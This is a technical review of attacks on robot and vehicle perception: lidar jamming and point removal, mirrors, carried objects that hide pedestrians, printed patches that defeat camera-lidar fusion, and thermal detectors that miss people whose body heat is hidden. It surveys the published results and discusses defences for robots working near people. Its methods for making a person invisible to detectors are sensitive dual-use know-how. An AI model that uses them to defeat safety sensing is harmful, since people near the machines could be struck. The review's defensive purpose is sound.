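A person 0.6 m wide and 1.75 m tall fits inside the narrowest area, which was 16° high, at about 6 m or farther. Any closer, the head or feet would stick out. The number of points left also matters. Kramer's lidar recorded an average of 135 points on a person at 5 to 10 m, so removing 90% of them would leave about 13.

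Detectors that use several consecutive scans did better. The best detector in most of the tests uses 32 scans, about three seconds of data. With 90% of the points removed, it missed 50% of vehicles, while a standard single-scan detector missed 77%. But even the multi-scan detectors relied mainly on the newest scan. The miss rate of one four-scan detector rose from zero to about 47% after a single attacked scan, and to about 90% when all four were affected. It fell to about 15% when the first clean scan arrived. A short interruption in the attack may therefore be enough for the robot to detect the person again.

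Defences that look for missing objects have trouble with ordinary gaps in the data. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty area, or shadow, behind it, so a shadow with nothing in front of it suggests that someone has removed an object from the data. You and colleagues built a check based on this idea and ran it on 7,481 scenes without any attack. It raised a false alarm in 61% of them, often because it mistook naturally sparse background for a shadow. The check might work better indoors, where walls behind a person return many points and make real shadows sharper, but the researchers did not test this.

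### Mirrors and shiny surfaces

Lidar can miss an object even when no other laser interferes with it. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed a flat 60 by 40 cm mirror between a parked car's lidar and a traffic cone 4 m away. They tested four mirror angles twice each, for ten seconds at a time. The cone, which appeared as a dense cluster of points without the mirror, vanished at all four angles.

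The mirror hid the cone and sent the lidar's pulses off in another direction, so the lidar recorded open road. An ordinary board of the same size would also have hidden the cone, but the lidar would have detected the board as an obstacle. The attack required no electronics, timing or access to the car's software.

A mirror can also make an object appear in the wrong place. Lidar plots each point along the straight line of the outgoing beam, so a reflected object appears behind the mirror, at the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the object. If a mirror is 3 m from a robot and a person stands 2 m from the mirror, the lidar can show a second person 5 m away, behind the mirror. Yahia and colleagues used this effect to create false obstacles that made a car's driving software brake.

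The researchers did not test mirrors on people. A mirror would have to be about as large as a person to hide someone standing right behind it, but one halfway between the robot and the person could be half as wide and half as tall. In a factory or hospital, ordinary shiny surfaces such as glass doors, polished steel cabinets or lift walls are a more likely problem. Coded pulses don't help against these surfaces, because all the light comes from the lidar itself. The researchers suggest thermal imaging and combining several sensors, but glass and polished metal also reflect heat, so they can mislead a thermal camera too.

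### When a carried object hides the carrier

A lidar detector can miss a person even when every measured distance is correct. In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with simulated pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed 3D figures in front of a car in three street scenes, changed the figures in several ways, and ran six lidar detectors on the results. The table gives the share of pedestrians found, averaged over all detectors and scenes.

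| Change to the pedestrian | Found on average | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 76% and 96% |
| Body structure altered (topology) | 68% | 16% and 90% |
| Body structure altered (connectivity) | 74% | 62% and 91% |
| Strength of the laser returns altered | 72% | 61% and 89% |
| Objects carried, such as boxes or umbrellas | 26% | 10% and 38% |

Carried objects affected all six detectors, while changing the body's structure or the strength of the returns affected some far more than others. According to the researchers, combining a person with other objects changes the overall distribution of points much more than the other alterations do, so the detector receives one cluster that looks like neither a person nor a box.

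In a separate test, a simple cube covered one part of the body at a time. Covering the torso made the detectors miss 80% of pedestrians on average, covering the feet 78%, and covering the head 52%.

They then searched for the most effective combinations of a verb, an object and a position, such as "push", "wheelchair" and "in front of the body". A generator turned each combination into a 3D figure, and they repeatedly adjusted the combination to lower one detector's score. To make the result usable outside the simulator, they limited the objects to 13 real kinds, including boxes, boards, folding chairs and guitar cases.

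The optimised combinations succeeded 88% of the time on average across the six detectors, although the search used only one of them. Combinations chosen at random succeeded 71% of the time, and those with only the verb optimised succeeded 63% of the time. Most of the effect therefore comes from carrying something large, and the search adds less.

Li and colleagues also tested the object outdoors with five people, on a test field for self-driving vehicles. One of them carried it towards a parked vehicle with a 128-beam lidar, walking in ten poses. The six detectors, which the team had adapted using real data from the lidar, missed the carrier between 82% and 91% of the time. With 32 beams, which give a sparser point cloud, they missed the carrier between 91% and 96% of the time. When the person walked across the view, the miss rate fell to between 72% and 83%, perhaps because the object covered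 less of the body from the side.

An attack counted as successful only if the detector drew no box or one that barely overlapped the person, so loosely drawn boxes did not inflate the result. But the researchers give no miss rate for the same person walking with empty hands. In the simulator, the detectors missed about 13% of unchanged pedestrians, and the real-world rate could be higher. The test shows that the effect exists outside the simulator, but with only one carrier at a time and ten poses, it does not give a reliable rate for people in general.

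The four kinds of lidar attack differ widely in what they require.

| Attack | Equipment | Access to a detector | Test conditions | Defences examined or suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Laser in view of the lidar | None | Real lidar, vehicles 3 to 59 m away | Coded pulses, analysis of the raw light record |
| Removing points in one direction | Laser that follows the lidar's scan | None, or the scores of a similar detector | Simulation, pedestrians up to 20 m away | Using several scans, checking for shadows |
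| Mirror | Flat mirror in front of the object | None | Real lidar, traffic cone 4 m away | Other types of sensor |
| Carried object | Everyday objects | None, or the scores of a similar detector | Simulation and a real lidar, pedestrians outdoors | None |

### Workers with loads

People at work unintentionally meet the conditions in the last row. Someone carrying a carton in front of their chest covers their torso, and someone pushing a loaded trolley covers their legs and feet. Hiding those two areas reduced detection the most in the simulator. When a person carries a sheet of plywood, the lidar may pick up little more than a flat surface with two feet below it.

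The size of the problem in a warehouse is uncertain. The six detectors were trained on street scenes, where few people carry large boxes, and the team then adapted them to its own simulated and outdoor data. A detector trained on warehouse staff should do better because its training data would include many more people carrying loads. Kramer's detectors likewise did better on people lying down when the training data included some. Li and colleagues did not try adding people with loads to the training data, so it is not clear how much of the loss that would recover. Training also cannot restore the information lost when a carton hides the torso.

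Unlike in jamming, the laser points on the carton are real and in the right place, so the robot still has evidence that something solid is in its path, even if the detector does not classify it as a person. How much that helps depends on whether the robot stops for any obstacle or only for people. A robot that keeps a larger distance from people than from boxes could still pass too close to someone carrying a box.

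A colour or thermal detector might find the same worker by their head, arms or legs, but Li and colleagues tested only lidar. A large load can also hide the body from every sensor at once. A test before installation should therefore include people carrying and pushing the loads used daily at the site, viewed from both the front and the side.

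## Does combining a camera with lidar stop attacks on one sensor or on both?

Tests on road-driving data only partly support the idea that combining a camera with lidar forces an attacker to fool both sensors. The idea is plausible because a printed shirt barely changes a point cloud, and a large carton can confuse a lidar detector whatever its colours. The protection depends largely on how the network merges the data and on whether the designer added lidar to a camera or a camera to lidar.

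### When fusion helps

The best evidence in favour comes from Wang and colleagues, who built four detectors on YOLOv4 so that differences in design would not affect the comparison. One used only colour images, and another used only lidar data, converted into two image-like maps. The third, an early-fusion detector, stacked these maps with the three colour channels, so its first layer mixed them. The fourth processed images and lidar maps separately and joined their features just before drawing boxes. Wang and colleagues call this late fusion, but in the terms used here it is mid fusion, because the network produces a single score.

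They trained all four networks from scratch, since one already trained on photographs might have ignored the lidar data. The test used 202 street scenes, one from each recording. Without an attack, mean average precision for cars, pedestrians and cyclists (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for mid fusion, 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone.

Wang and colleagues used digital attacks that slightly changed the colour of every pixel or shifted the laser points a short distance, in whatever direction did the most harm. A restricted version changed only the data inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what a sticker could do. The fused detectors generally held up better than the camera detector when the images were attacked, and held up much better than the lidar detector when the lidar data was attacked. Early fusion clearly beat mid fusion when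 the attack changed the whole image, but the two were nearly equal in the other tests.

These results show that adding lidar to a camera helps against an attack on the camera, but they show less about the best way to add it. A separate lidar detector would still have scored 0.238 however badly the attack distorted the image, and neither fused detector has such a guarantee.

### Training against attacks on one channel

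Adversarial training often protected the fused detectors less than the camera detector. Training the early-fusion detector on whole-image attacks lowered its score on unaltered data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also scored lower under image attacks than it had before this training, partly because its starting score was lower. The exception was very strong attacks, which defeated every detector. The mid-fusion detector, trained the same way, drew a far too large box around a car in one example. Wang and colleagues note that such a box is safe in the sense that it contains the car, but similar boxes around people would block most aisles for a robot.

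Training on whole-image attacks also made the fused detectors much weaker against attacks on the lidar data. Training on lidar attacks usually weakened them against image attacks too, but the effect was smaller. A network trained on attacked images probably learns to rely more on lidar, which would make errors in the lidar data more damaging.

Wang and colleagues found that training on realistic lidar attacks, limited to the boxes around cars, reduced performance on unaltered data less than training on attacks that shifted the whole point cloud. The early-fusion detector scored 0.338 on unaltered data after training on the restricted attacks, compared with 0.301 after training on the others. The mid-fusion detector trained on the restricted attacks kept all its resistance to image attacks.

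Training on attacks against both channels at once avoided some of these problems, but the gains were small, and every fused detector still did worse than the original against lidar attacks limited to cars. A supplier's statement that a fused detector has had adversarial training therefore means little unless the supplier has tested attacks on each sensor separately, including the one left out of training.

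### A printed patch on the ground

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) used a white-box attack on six camera-lidar 3D object detectors, manipulating only the camera input. The detectors were among the most accurate of their time.

The researchers first found which parts of a picture each detector was sensitive to. They optimised a disturbance covering the whole picture and penalised its area, so that it shrank to the regions where it lowered the detection scores most. For four of the detectors, these regions lay mainly on the objects. For the other two, both named BEVFusion (one from MIT and one from Peking University, PKU), they covered the whole scene, including empty road.

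Cheng and colleagues used this map to choose the attack for each detector. A patch on the ground could hide everything near it from the two BEVFusion detectors, but for the others the patch had to be on the object. The ground patch measured 2 by 2.5 m and lay 7 m in front of a car waiting at a junction. They optimised it on the first half of a recording and tested it on the second half, in which people and vehicles had moved. For the attack on a single object, they digitally placed a 1 by 1 m patch on the back of a vehicle.

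| Detector | Pedestrian AP, no patch | Pedestrian AP, ground patch | Vehicle score, no patch | Vehicle score, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.989 | 0.337 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.990 | 0.242 | 0.712 | 0.168 |

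The patch on the vehicle pushed the average score for each of the six detectors below 0.3, the minimum at which they reported an object. The ground patch is more worrying for people near machines, because it hid pedestrians who wore and carried nothing unusual.

Cheng and colleagues also printed the ground patch and photographed three people standing near it. In 30 frames of the original recording, they replaced the front camera's image with these photographs, placing the people where the original pedestrians had stood, and kept the recorded lidar data. The average score for the three people was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. The patch therefore still worked after being printed and photographed, but no lidar measured these three people, and their positions only approximately matched those of the original pedestrians.

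Distance limited the attack. With a larger patch (3 by 5 m), pedestrian AP on the PKU detector fell by between 48% and 76% when the patch was 7 to 9 m away, by 17% at 9.5 m and by 1% at 10 m. The patch was also made for one known place, which restricts attacks on passing cars more than attacks on a robot that drives through the same aisle every day.

Only two detectors were vulnerable to the ground patch, probably because of how they process images. Both are BEVFusion detectors that use a transformer for this step, so a patch can affect the detection of objects far from it in the image. At least three of the others use an older convolutional design, which relies mainly on small neighbourhoods of the image. When the researchers retrained the MIT detector with a convolutional design, its sensitive regions moved towards the objects. Choosing a detector with a convolutional design may therefore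 help against ground patches, but it would not protect against a pattern on the person.

### Why an unimportant camera can still decide the result

The camera contributes little to these detectors. On the full set of driving data, the PKU detector scored 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with both sensors. Cheng and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the images lowered the scores of fused detectors much less than adding it to the lidar data.

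It seems odd that an attack through the less important sensor could work so well. The weighted sum used earlier to describe mid fusion explains why, even when the camera has a low weight:

fused value = 0.2 × image value + 0.8 × lidar value

Suppose both values are 1 for a person in plain view, and the network reports a person when their weighted sum is above 0.5. If the camera fails and its value drops to 0, the sum is 0.8 and the network still finds the person. But an optimised pattern can push the image value below 0. At −3, the sum is 0.2 and the network misses the person, although the lidar value is still 1. Training sets the weights using ordinary pictures, and a low weight does not limit how far an unusual picture can push the value it multiplies.

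Covering the lens or adding noise is therefore a poor test of resistance to attack. A fused detector can easily pass that test and still be vulnerable to a printed pattern.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, reached a similar result with an object on a car's roof. They optimised one shape and colouring to hide any car that carried it, and rendered it into both the camera images and the lidar point clouds of two large driving datasets. To see which sensor mattered, they optimised the object against one branch of the detector at a time, while still rendering it for both sensors. The object optimised against the lidar branch had little effect, and the one optimised against the image branch had much more. They concluded that adding images had made the detector more vulnerable than one using lidar alone.

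This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found fusion more robust, because the two studies start from different sensors. Wang's detectors draw boxes in a flat picture, where the camera is the stronger sensor, and their main gain was over a camera detector under an image attack. Tu's detector locates cars on a map seen from above and relies mostly on lidar, which a coloured object barely affects. Adding lidar to a camera gives a detector some evidence that a printed pattern can't alter, whereas adding a camera to lidar improves ordinary accuracy but lets printed patterns affect a detector that was almost immune to them.

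In Tu's tests, adversarial training combined with filtering noise from the network's features greatly reduced missed detections. The combination was less effective against false detections of distant cars, a side effect of the attack. Each pixel covers a long line of possible positions in space, so when the network assigned image features to the wrong position along that line, a disturbance on one car's roof could appear elsewhere.

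### One object that hides from both sensors

A separate lidar detector would protect against patterns that affect only the camera, but not against an object that defeats both sensors. Cao and colleagues made such an object by changing only its shape, which affects the camera image as well as the laser returns because it alters the object's outline and shading. They started with a 3D model of an ordinary item such as a traffic cone and moved points on its surface in small steps. At each step they simulated both the camera image and the laser returns, and kept changes that made the object harder to detect.

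The white-box attack targeted the detection systems in two open-source driving programs, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. It succeeded more than 91% of the time across three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes. Objects made for one fusion method also worked against another about 75% of the time.

Cao and colleagues then 3D-printed the objects. In 107 of 108 scans, a real lidar on a vehicle failed to detect one of them. They tested the camera and lidar together at miniature scale, and both missed the object at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. This result matters because the simulation included everything that happens after detection, such as tracking and braking.

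A human-like figure is closer to the case of a robot working near a person. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit text descriptions of a standing person, for instance by adding a bag or changing the clothing. An image generator turned each description into a 3D figure. The team inserted the figure into recorded street scenes, 5 to 15 m ahead of a car, and simulated the camera image and laser returns. They kept edits that lowered the scores of two detectors, one using only the camera and the other using camera and lidar together. The search needed only the detectors' final boxes and scores.

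The table gives the percentage of views in which each detector missed the figure. The views cover ten scenes, with five moments per scene and the figure facing four directions at each moment.

| How the team made the figure | Camera detector | Fused detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Random edits | 14.1 | 35.0 | 13.9 |
| Optimised against the camera detector | 78.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 |
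| Optimised against the fused detector | 15.0 | 87.0 | 13.7 |
| Optimised against both | 68.0 | 96.0 | 64.0 |

The 1% joint miss rate in the first row is what independent errors would produce, since 5% of 20% is 1%. This is weak evidence of independence, because 1% of 200 views is only two cases. Any such independence offers little protection against a figure designed to defeat both detectors, which raises the share of joint misses to 64% in the last row.

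The middle rows are more encouraging, because a figure optimised against the camera detector hardly affected the fused one, and the reverse was also largely true. If an attacker can query only one of the two detectors, the pair still finds the figure about 80% of the time or more. But the fused detector missed the final figure more often than the camera detector did, so the lidar data did not make it harder to fool.

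As in some of the earlier tests, the overlap rule inflates the miss rate, and it is especially strict for the fused detector's 3D boxes. For a person 0.6 m wide, a box of the right size fails if it is 20 cm off to one side.

The team also made a new figure for each moment in the recordings, using 800 queries each time, rather than one costume that works everywhere. When they tested the figures on a different camera detector, 53.7% still escaped both the camera and lidar detectors, and on a different set of driving data 58.9% did. Their comparison with older attacks is less reliable because it lists Cao and colleagues' method as fooling the camera detector in 18.6% of trials but both detectors in 20.9%, which is impossible if both percentages count the same trials.

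Nobody has built one of these figures. A person could copy the bag and clothing but not an altered body shape, and *Agent-OBJ* does not separate the effects of the three.

### False points in the camera's line of sight

An attacker can also leave the camera alone and add false lidar points that match what the camera shows. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested a simpler attack, in which false laser echoes create a car on empty road. Fusion worked very well against this attack, which succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fused detectors because the camera showed nothing there.

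They then placed the false points in line with a real car. A camera records direction but not distance. A point at sideways position x and distance z appears in the image at

u = f × x / z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both x and z leaves u unchanged, so a box in the image corresponds to a widening, pyramid-shaped region of space called a frustum. False points anywhere in that region fit the camera's view of the real object.

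Many fused detectors find an object in the image, collect the laser points inside its frustum and fit a 3D box to them. If the detector fits the box to false points instead of the real ones, it reports a real object at a false distance. Some designs allow only one 3D box for each box in the image, so the false box replaces the real one.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested three detectors that used only lidar and five that combined lidar with a camera. In more than 75 million simulated attacks, all eight were significantly vulnerable. The attacker needed to know roughly where the target was, but nothing about the detector. A random cluster of false lidar points worked about as well as points forming the outline of a car. They also showed with real equipment that the attack was feasible.

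For a robot, the dangerous version of the attack makes a person seem further away than they are. If a person at 6 m appears to be at 12 m, the robot has no reason to slow down, even though the camera has detected them correctly. An OR rule that checks only whether a person is present would not help. The robot should also act on the nearest distance that any sensor reports in the person's direction.

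### What consistency checks catch

Fusion filters out crude false objects, and several defences extend this idea by looking for contradictions in the data. Some check whether the lidar data is physically plausible. If many laser points appear to lie behind an object, as though the beams had passed through it, the object is probably false. Others use the laser shadows described earlier. Hallyburton and colleagues describe a defence called LIFE, which compares the two sensors. It matches camera detections with lidar detections, compares points in the image with measured distances, and predicts what each sensor should record next.

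Checking whether a detected object is real mostly prevents false stops. A missed person is harder to catch because there may be no detection to check. The table shows what two kinds of comparison should find, judging by how they work.

| Event | Camera and lidar detections | Raw image and measured distances |
|---|---|---|
| A printed pattern hides a person from the camera detector only | Disagree | Agree |
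| Interference removes the lidar points on a person | Disagree | Disagree |
| False lidar points appear in an empty place | Disagree | Disagree |
| False lidar points appear in line with a real person | Often agree | Often agree |
| A person's clothing and load hide them from both detectors | Agree that nobody is there | Agree |

The first row shows why comparing raw data does nothing against printed clothing. The camera correctly records the print and the lidar correctly records the body, so their measurements don't conflict. The error arises in the network that interprets the image, and only a second interpretation can reveal it.

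Hallyburton and colleagues designed the attack in the fourth row to keep the camera and lidar consistent, and they report that it escaped existing defences. Simple geometry suggests that software could also check whether a person's implied height is plausible. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall at 6 m is 175 pixels high in the image. If the lidar wrongly places them at 12 m, those 175 pixels would imply a height of 3.5 m, which software could reject. But the check would miss the error for someone crouching at a height of 90 cm, because they would appear to be a normal person of 1.8 m at the false distance.

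Khan and colleagues give an example of the opposite false agreement, in which the camera and lidar data both show a person who isn't there. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and added a matching cluster of laser points. The detector reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. A robot would stop for this false person. Khan and colleagues describe the detector as a fusion version of PointPillars, but Hallyburton and colleagues use PointPillars as a lidar-only detector, so it is hard to tell how much the pasted picture contributed. The example still shows that agreement between sensors is weak evidence if one person could have arranged both signals.

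A network with early or mid fusion has no separate detections to compare. To use the first kind of check, a builder has to run a camera detector and a lidar detector alongside it, which takes more computing power. The robot can then also stop whenever any of the three networks detects a person. A patch that fools only the fused network would no longer hide anyone.

### What to do when the sensors disagree

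Detecting a contradiction between sensors does not show which one is wrong, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues note in existing attack alarms. They add that the outcome of a camera attack on late fusion depends on how much weight the system gives each sensor. Always favoring lidar would have defeated the ground patch, but it would help someone who attacks the lidar.

Disagreement is also common without an attack. In the *Agent-OBJ* baseline, exactly one of the two detectors reported the figure in 23% of views. Dismissing those cases would have missed the figure in 24% of all views, compared with 1% if either report was treated as a person. Frost, darkness or a shifted sensor can cause similar disagreement, so an alarm triggered by it shouldn't be taken as proof of an attack.

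A slow robot often does not have to determine which sensor is right. If only one detector reports a person, the robot can slow down at once, take more images and stop if the report persists. At 1 m per second and ten images per second, it travels 30 cm while taking three more images. It only has to determine how close the possible person is and whether it can still stop in time.

A warehouse robot that stops when its camera and lidar disagree mostly loses time. A road vehicle that stops suddenly can be hit from behind, as Cao and colleagues point out. Stopping at every disagreement also lets anyone with a poster or a laser pointer halt the robot. Recording each disagreement with its images helps staff find out whether the cause is an attack, a fault or a badly placed mirror.

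Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, drones and ground robots and followed errors from the sensor to the vehicle's movement. An attack affects that movement only if its error survives fusion and the steps after it. Tracking, which links detections over time, can retain a person whom the detector misses in a few images, but it can also turn an intermittent false signal into a steady one. Miss rates for single images therefore don't translate directly into collision rates, and a test of the complete robot is more informative.

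### From cars and cones to people

In their April 2026 review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, Khan and colleagues found only seven that attacked systems with several sensors. Two of the seven concern how a vehicle works out its own position, and four of the other five are the studies by Cao, Tu, Hallyburton and Cheng described above. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Khan and colleagues also found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it stops that attack. The review excludes robots, so it doesn't show how often researchers have tested attacks on them.

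Most of the evidence concerns vehicles and road obstacles rather than people. A pattern in one channel should be just as able to outweigh correct data in the other when the object is a person, because the effect comes from how the network merges features, not the type of object. Cheng and colleagues have direct evidence for this in the pedestrian scores and the three photographed people.

Patterns worn on the body are less certain to work. In a simulator, Cheng and colleagues tried smaller patches on a vehicle, including one 50 cm square, about the size of the front of a shirt. It lowered the vehicle's score from 0.71 to 0.15 at 5 m and from 0.68 to 0.19 at 8 m, but at 10 m the score was still 0.40, above the threshold. A patch that size would cover a much larger share of a person's body, which should make the attack easier, but folds in the cloth and movement should make it harder. None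 of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

Attacks with false lidar points may well be easier against people than against cars, which return many more points. Hallyburton and colleagues assumed that an attacker can add up to 200 points, more than Kramer's dense lidar recorded on an average person even at 5 to 10 m. But the attacker has to keep the equipment aimed at the robot's lidar, which is difficult in a busy hall with shelves in the way.

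The printed-object attacks apply least directly to people, because a designer can reshape a cone freely but a person can change their outline only through what they wear or carry. In the earlier tests with boxes and boards, carried objects alone hid many people from lidar detectors, and a pattern printed on the same object could affect the camera. That combination would be the closest equivalent to Cao's cone, but none of the studies described here tried it on a real person with a camera and lidar recording at the same time.

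## What happens to visible-thermal detectors when a person's heat is hidden?

A camera-lidar detector's resistance to attack depends largely on which sensor its network relies on. Visible-thermal detectors also tend to rely on one sensor, usually the thermal camera. Even when nobody is attacking, they can miss a person in plain view because clothing, glass or a warm wall hides the person's heat.

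### How a network learns that no heat means no person

A person usually appears in both the colour and thermal images by day, but often only in the thermal image at night. In *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) counted the images in three widely used sets of street scenes and found both situations, but no scenes in which a person is clear in colour and hidden from the thermal camera.

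Suppose a training set shows 100 people by day and 50 by night. All 150 have a warm outline, but only 100 have a clear outline in colour. A network that requires a warm outline misses none of these people. It may also raise fewer false alarms, because a poster or a shop dummy looks like a person in colour but gives off no body heat. Nothing in training corrects the rule that a person must show heat, so the network also applies it to a firefighter in insulating clothing. This is an example of modality bias, in which a fused detector relies too heavily on one sensor because that sensor was reliable in the training data.

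The same detector design can come to depend more on heat or more on colour, depending on the data. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection*, tested DAMSDet, the mid-fusion detector from the heat-lamp tests, on two sets of images. On pedestrians filmed mostly at night, its AP, averaged over several overlap requirements, was 69.6 with both images, 69.3 with only the thermal image and 15.0 with only the colour image. On traffic scenes that also include traffic lights and vehicles, its AP was 52.9 with both, 26.9 with only thermal and 46.6 with only colour.

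Darkness does not fully explain the score of 15.0. *Admoab-DETR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists five ordinary colour detectors that scored between 43 and 54 on the same night-time images. So the colour images contained enough information to find most of the people, but the fused detector had not learned to use it.

Zhou, Chen and Cao (2020), in *Improving Multispectral Pedestrian Detection by Addressing Modality Imbalance Problems*, built a detector called MBNet to address the imbalance between day and night. A small extra network estimates from the colour image whether it is day or night, and MBNet uses that estimate to adjust how much each image counts. This helps when the colour image is dark, but an estimate of the lighting does not show whether a person's heat is hidden.

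### A thousand pairs with hidden heat

To test for the bias directly, Kim, Shin and colleagues filmed eight volunteers on streets and indoors, up to 15 m from a paired colour and thermal camera. They picked 1,000 image pairs from the videos. In 737 pairs, people stand behind a window, which blocks long-wave infrared but not visible light. In the other 263, some people wear clothing that hides their heat, either firefighting gear (150 pairs) or low-emissivity clothing worn by people acting as criminals (113 pairs). These 263 pairs also include people in ordinary clothes for comparison.

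The researchers trained each detector on ordinary street images, deliberately leaving out hidden-heat images, and then tested it on the new pairs. The table gives AP for detectors trained on FLIR, one of the street sets. The last three rows come from the group's follow-up paper, *MSCoTDet* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024), which also tested single-sensor detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary street images | Hidden-heat images |
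|---|---|---|
| Halfway Fusion (mid fusion) | 75.9 | 13.2 |
| CFT (mid fusion) | 84.1 | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty-guided (mid fusion) | 84.7 | 12.2 |
| Uncertainty-guided, with the 2024 correction | 87.8 | 57.1 |
| Colour only | 76.1 | 54.2 |
| Thermal only | 85.7 | 19.3 |
| Colour and thermal separately, higher score kept | 88.6 | 59.0 |

Halfway Fusion and the colour-only detector score almost the same on ordinary images, but the colour-only detector scores about four times as high on hidden-heat images. The other two uncorrected fused detectors are clearly better than the colour-only detector on ordinary images and far worse on hidden-heat images. On the hidden-heat images, all three score even lower than the thermal-only detector, which can still find the people in ordinary clothes. A buyer who compared these detectors on street images would therefore choose the ones most likely to miss people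 whose heat is hidden, such as firefighters.

The uncertainty-guided detector is meant to give less weight to a sensor whose evidence looks doubtful. That probably fails here because a window looks clear and plausible in a thermal image, as a smooth surface with nobody there. MBNet's day-and-night weighting did not solve the problem either. After training on KAIST, another street dataset, MBNet scored 18.9 on the hidden-heat pairs.

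The scores also vary a lot with the training data. Halfway Fusion scored 37.0 after training on KAIST, 13.2 after FLIR and 8.8 after a third set, CVC-14, whose colour and thermal images often do not line up. The corrected detector scored 70.4, 57.1 and 35.0 respectively. The colour-only detector also scored lower after CVC-14 (31.1) than after FLIR (54.2), so part of the drop between those two sets is not due to heat.

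These comparisons have some weaknesses. The single-sensor detectors use a newer type of network than Halfway Fusion does. *MSCoTDet* also appears to contain copying errors. It lists some of the earlier paper's KAIST results under FLIR, and two of its rows give identical miss rates for different detectors. The images were hand-picked and show only eight volunteers, and nearly three-quarters of the pairs show people behind glass. A robot often cannot reach a person behind a window, so missing them may do no harm, but missing someone in protective clothing could. The scores combine both kinds of scene, so they don't show which was harder.

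### Subtracting the thermal image's effect

The correction applies to the detector's score for each candidate region of the image. Kim, Shin and colleagues give the network three outputs, one each from the merged features, the colour features alone and the thermal features alone. Each output gives the region one rating for "person" and another for "background". The full score for each label is the logarithm of its three ratings multiplied together.

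The network then estimates how much of the score comes from the thermal image alone, by replacing the merged and colour inputs with fixed neutral values. It subtracts this estimate only when the colour and thermal outputs disagree:

corrected score = full score − D × thermal-only score

D is 1 if one output favours "person" and the other "background", and 0 if they agree.

In an invented example, a firefighter gets these ratings:

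| Label | Merged | Colour | Thermal | All three multiplied | Thermal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| Background | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.067 | 0.07 |

With all three ratings, "background" wins by a factor of five. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so the correction cancels the thermal rating, and "person" wins by almost four to one. (The neutral values cancel too if they are the same for both labels.)

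The thermal and colour images also conflict at night, when the thermal image shows the person but the colour image is dark. The correction then removes the more reliable thermal evidence, and the detector finds the person only if the merged rating is strong enough to outweigh the colour rating. The researchers therefore apply the correction during training too, which makes the merged features more likely to contain the information the detector needs at night.

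A simpler version of the method trained the detector normally and subtracted the thermal effect only when the detector was run, whether or not the sensors disagreed. With training on KAIST, this version raised AP on hidden-heat images from 21.7 to 57.1, but it also raised the log-average miss rate on ordinary KAIST images from 8.7% to 27.3%. This rate averages the share of people missed over settings that range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The full method reached an AP of 70.4 on hidden-heat images and kept the miss rate on ordinary ones at 8.5%.

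The correction slightly worsens detection on some ordinary images. The miss rate rose from 5.1% to 5.9% on KAIST at night and from 23.9% to 27.8% on CVC-14 by day, although the overall miss rate fell on both datasets. Kim, Chung and colleagues also note that the subtraction leaves detections with low confidence scores. AP does not reflect this problem, but a robot with a fixed confidence threshold might discard a person whom the correction had recovered.

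Their own method uses language models to describe each candidate region in the visible and thermal images and judge whether a person is there. When trained on FLIR, it raised AP on the hidden-heat images to 67.3. But running large language models on every candidate may be too slow for a moving robot.

A much simpler remedy, shown in the last row of the first table, is to run two separate detectors and keep the higher score for each person. This reached 59.0 on hidden heat, slightly more than the colour detector alone and about the same as the 2024 correction. It also did well on ordinary images. The same late-fusion rule still reported the person in the earlier example of a patch on the colour side, and it works here for the same reason.

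Late fusion does not help if it leaves out the colour detector. The group also tested a version of Chen and colleagues' Bayes' rule method that combined an early-fusion, a mid-fusion and a thermal detector. It scored only 17.2, presumably because all three detectors depended on heat.

### The same detector with and without a useful thermal image

A newer experiment compares designs more fairly because they all use the same type of detector, DINO. In *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined colour and thermal versions of DINO in several ways, then reduced the contrast of every thermal image to zero, leaving a uniform grey picture. The table gives average precision across all object types in two image sets, including cars as well as people.

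| Design | FLIR: both images | FLIR: thermal flat | M3FD: both images | M3FD: thermal flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour detector alone | – | 68.6 | – | 86.7 |
| Early fusion | 76.9 | 40.0 | 85.7 | 59.8 |
| Mid fusion | 79.2 | 17.8 | 87.6 | 64.9 |
| Late fusion | 79.2 | 69.2 | 88.4 | 87.4 |
| Exchange of candidates | 83.1 | 68.0 | 90.4 | 84.9 |

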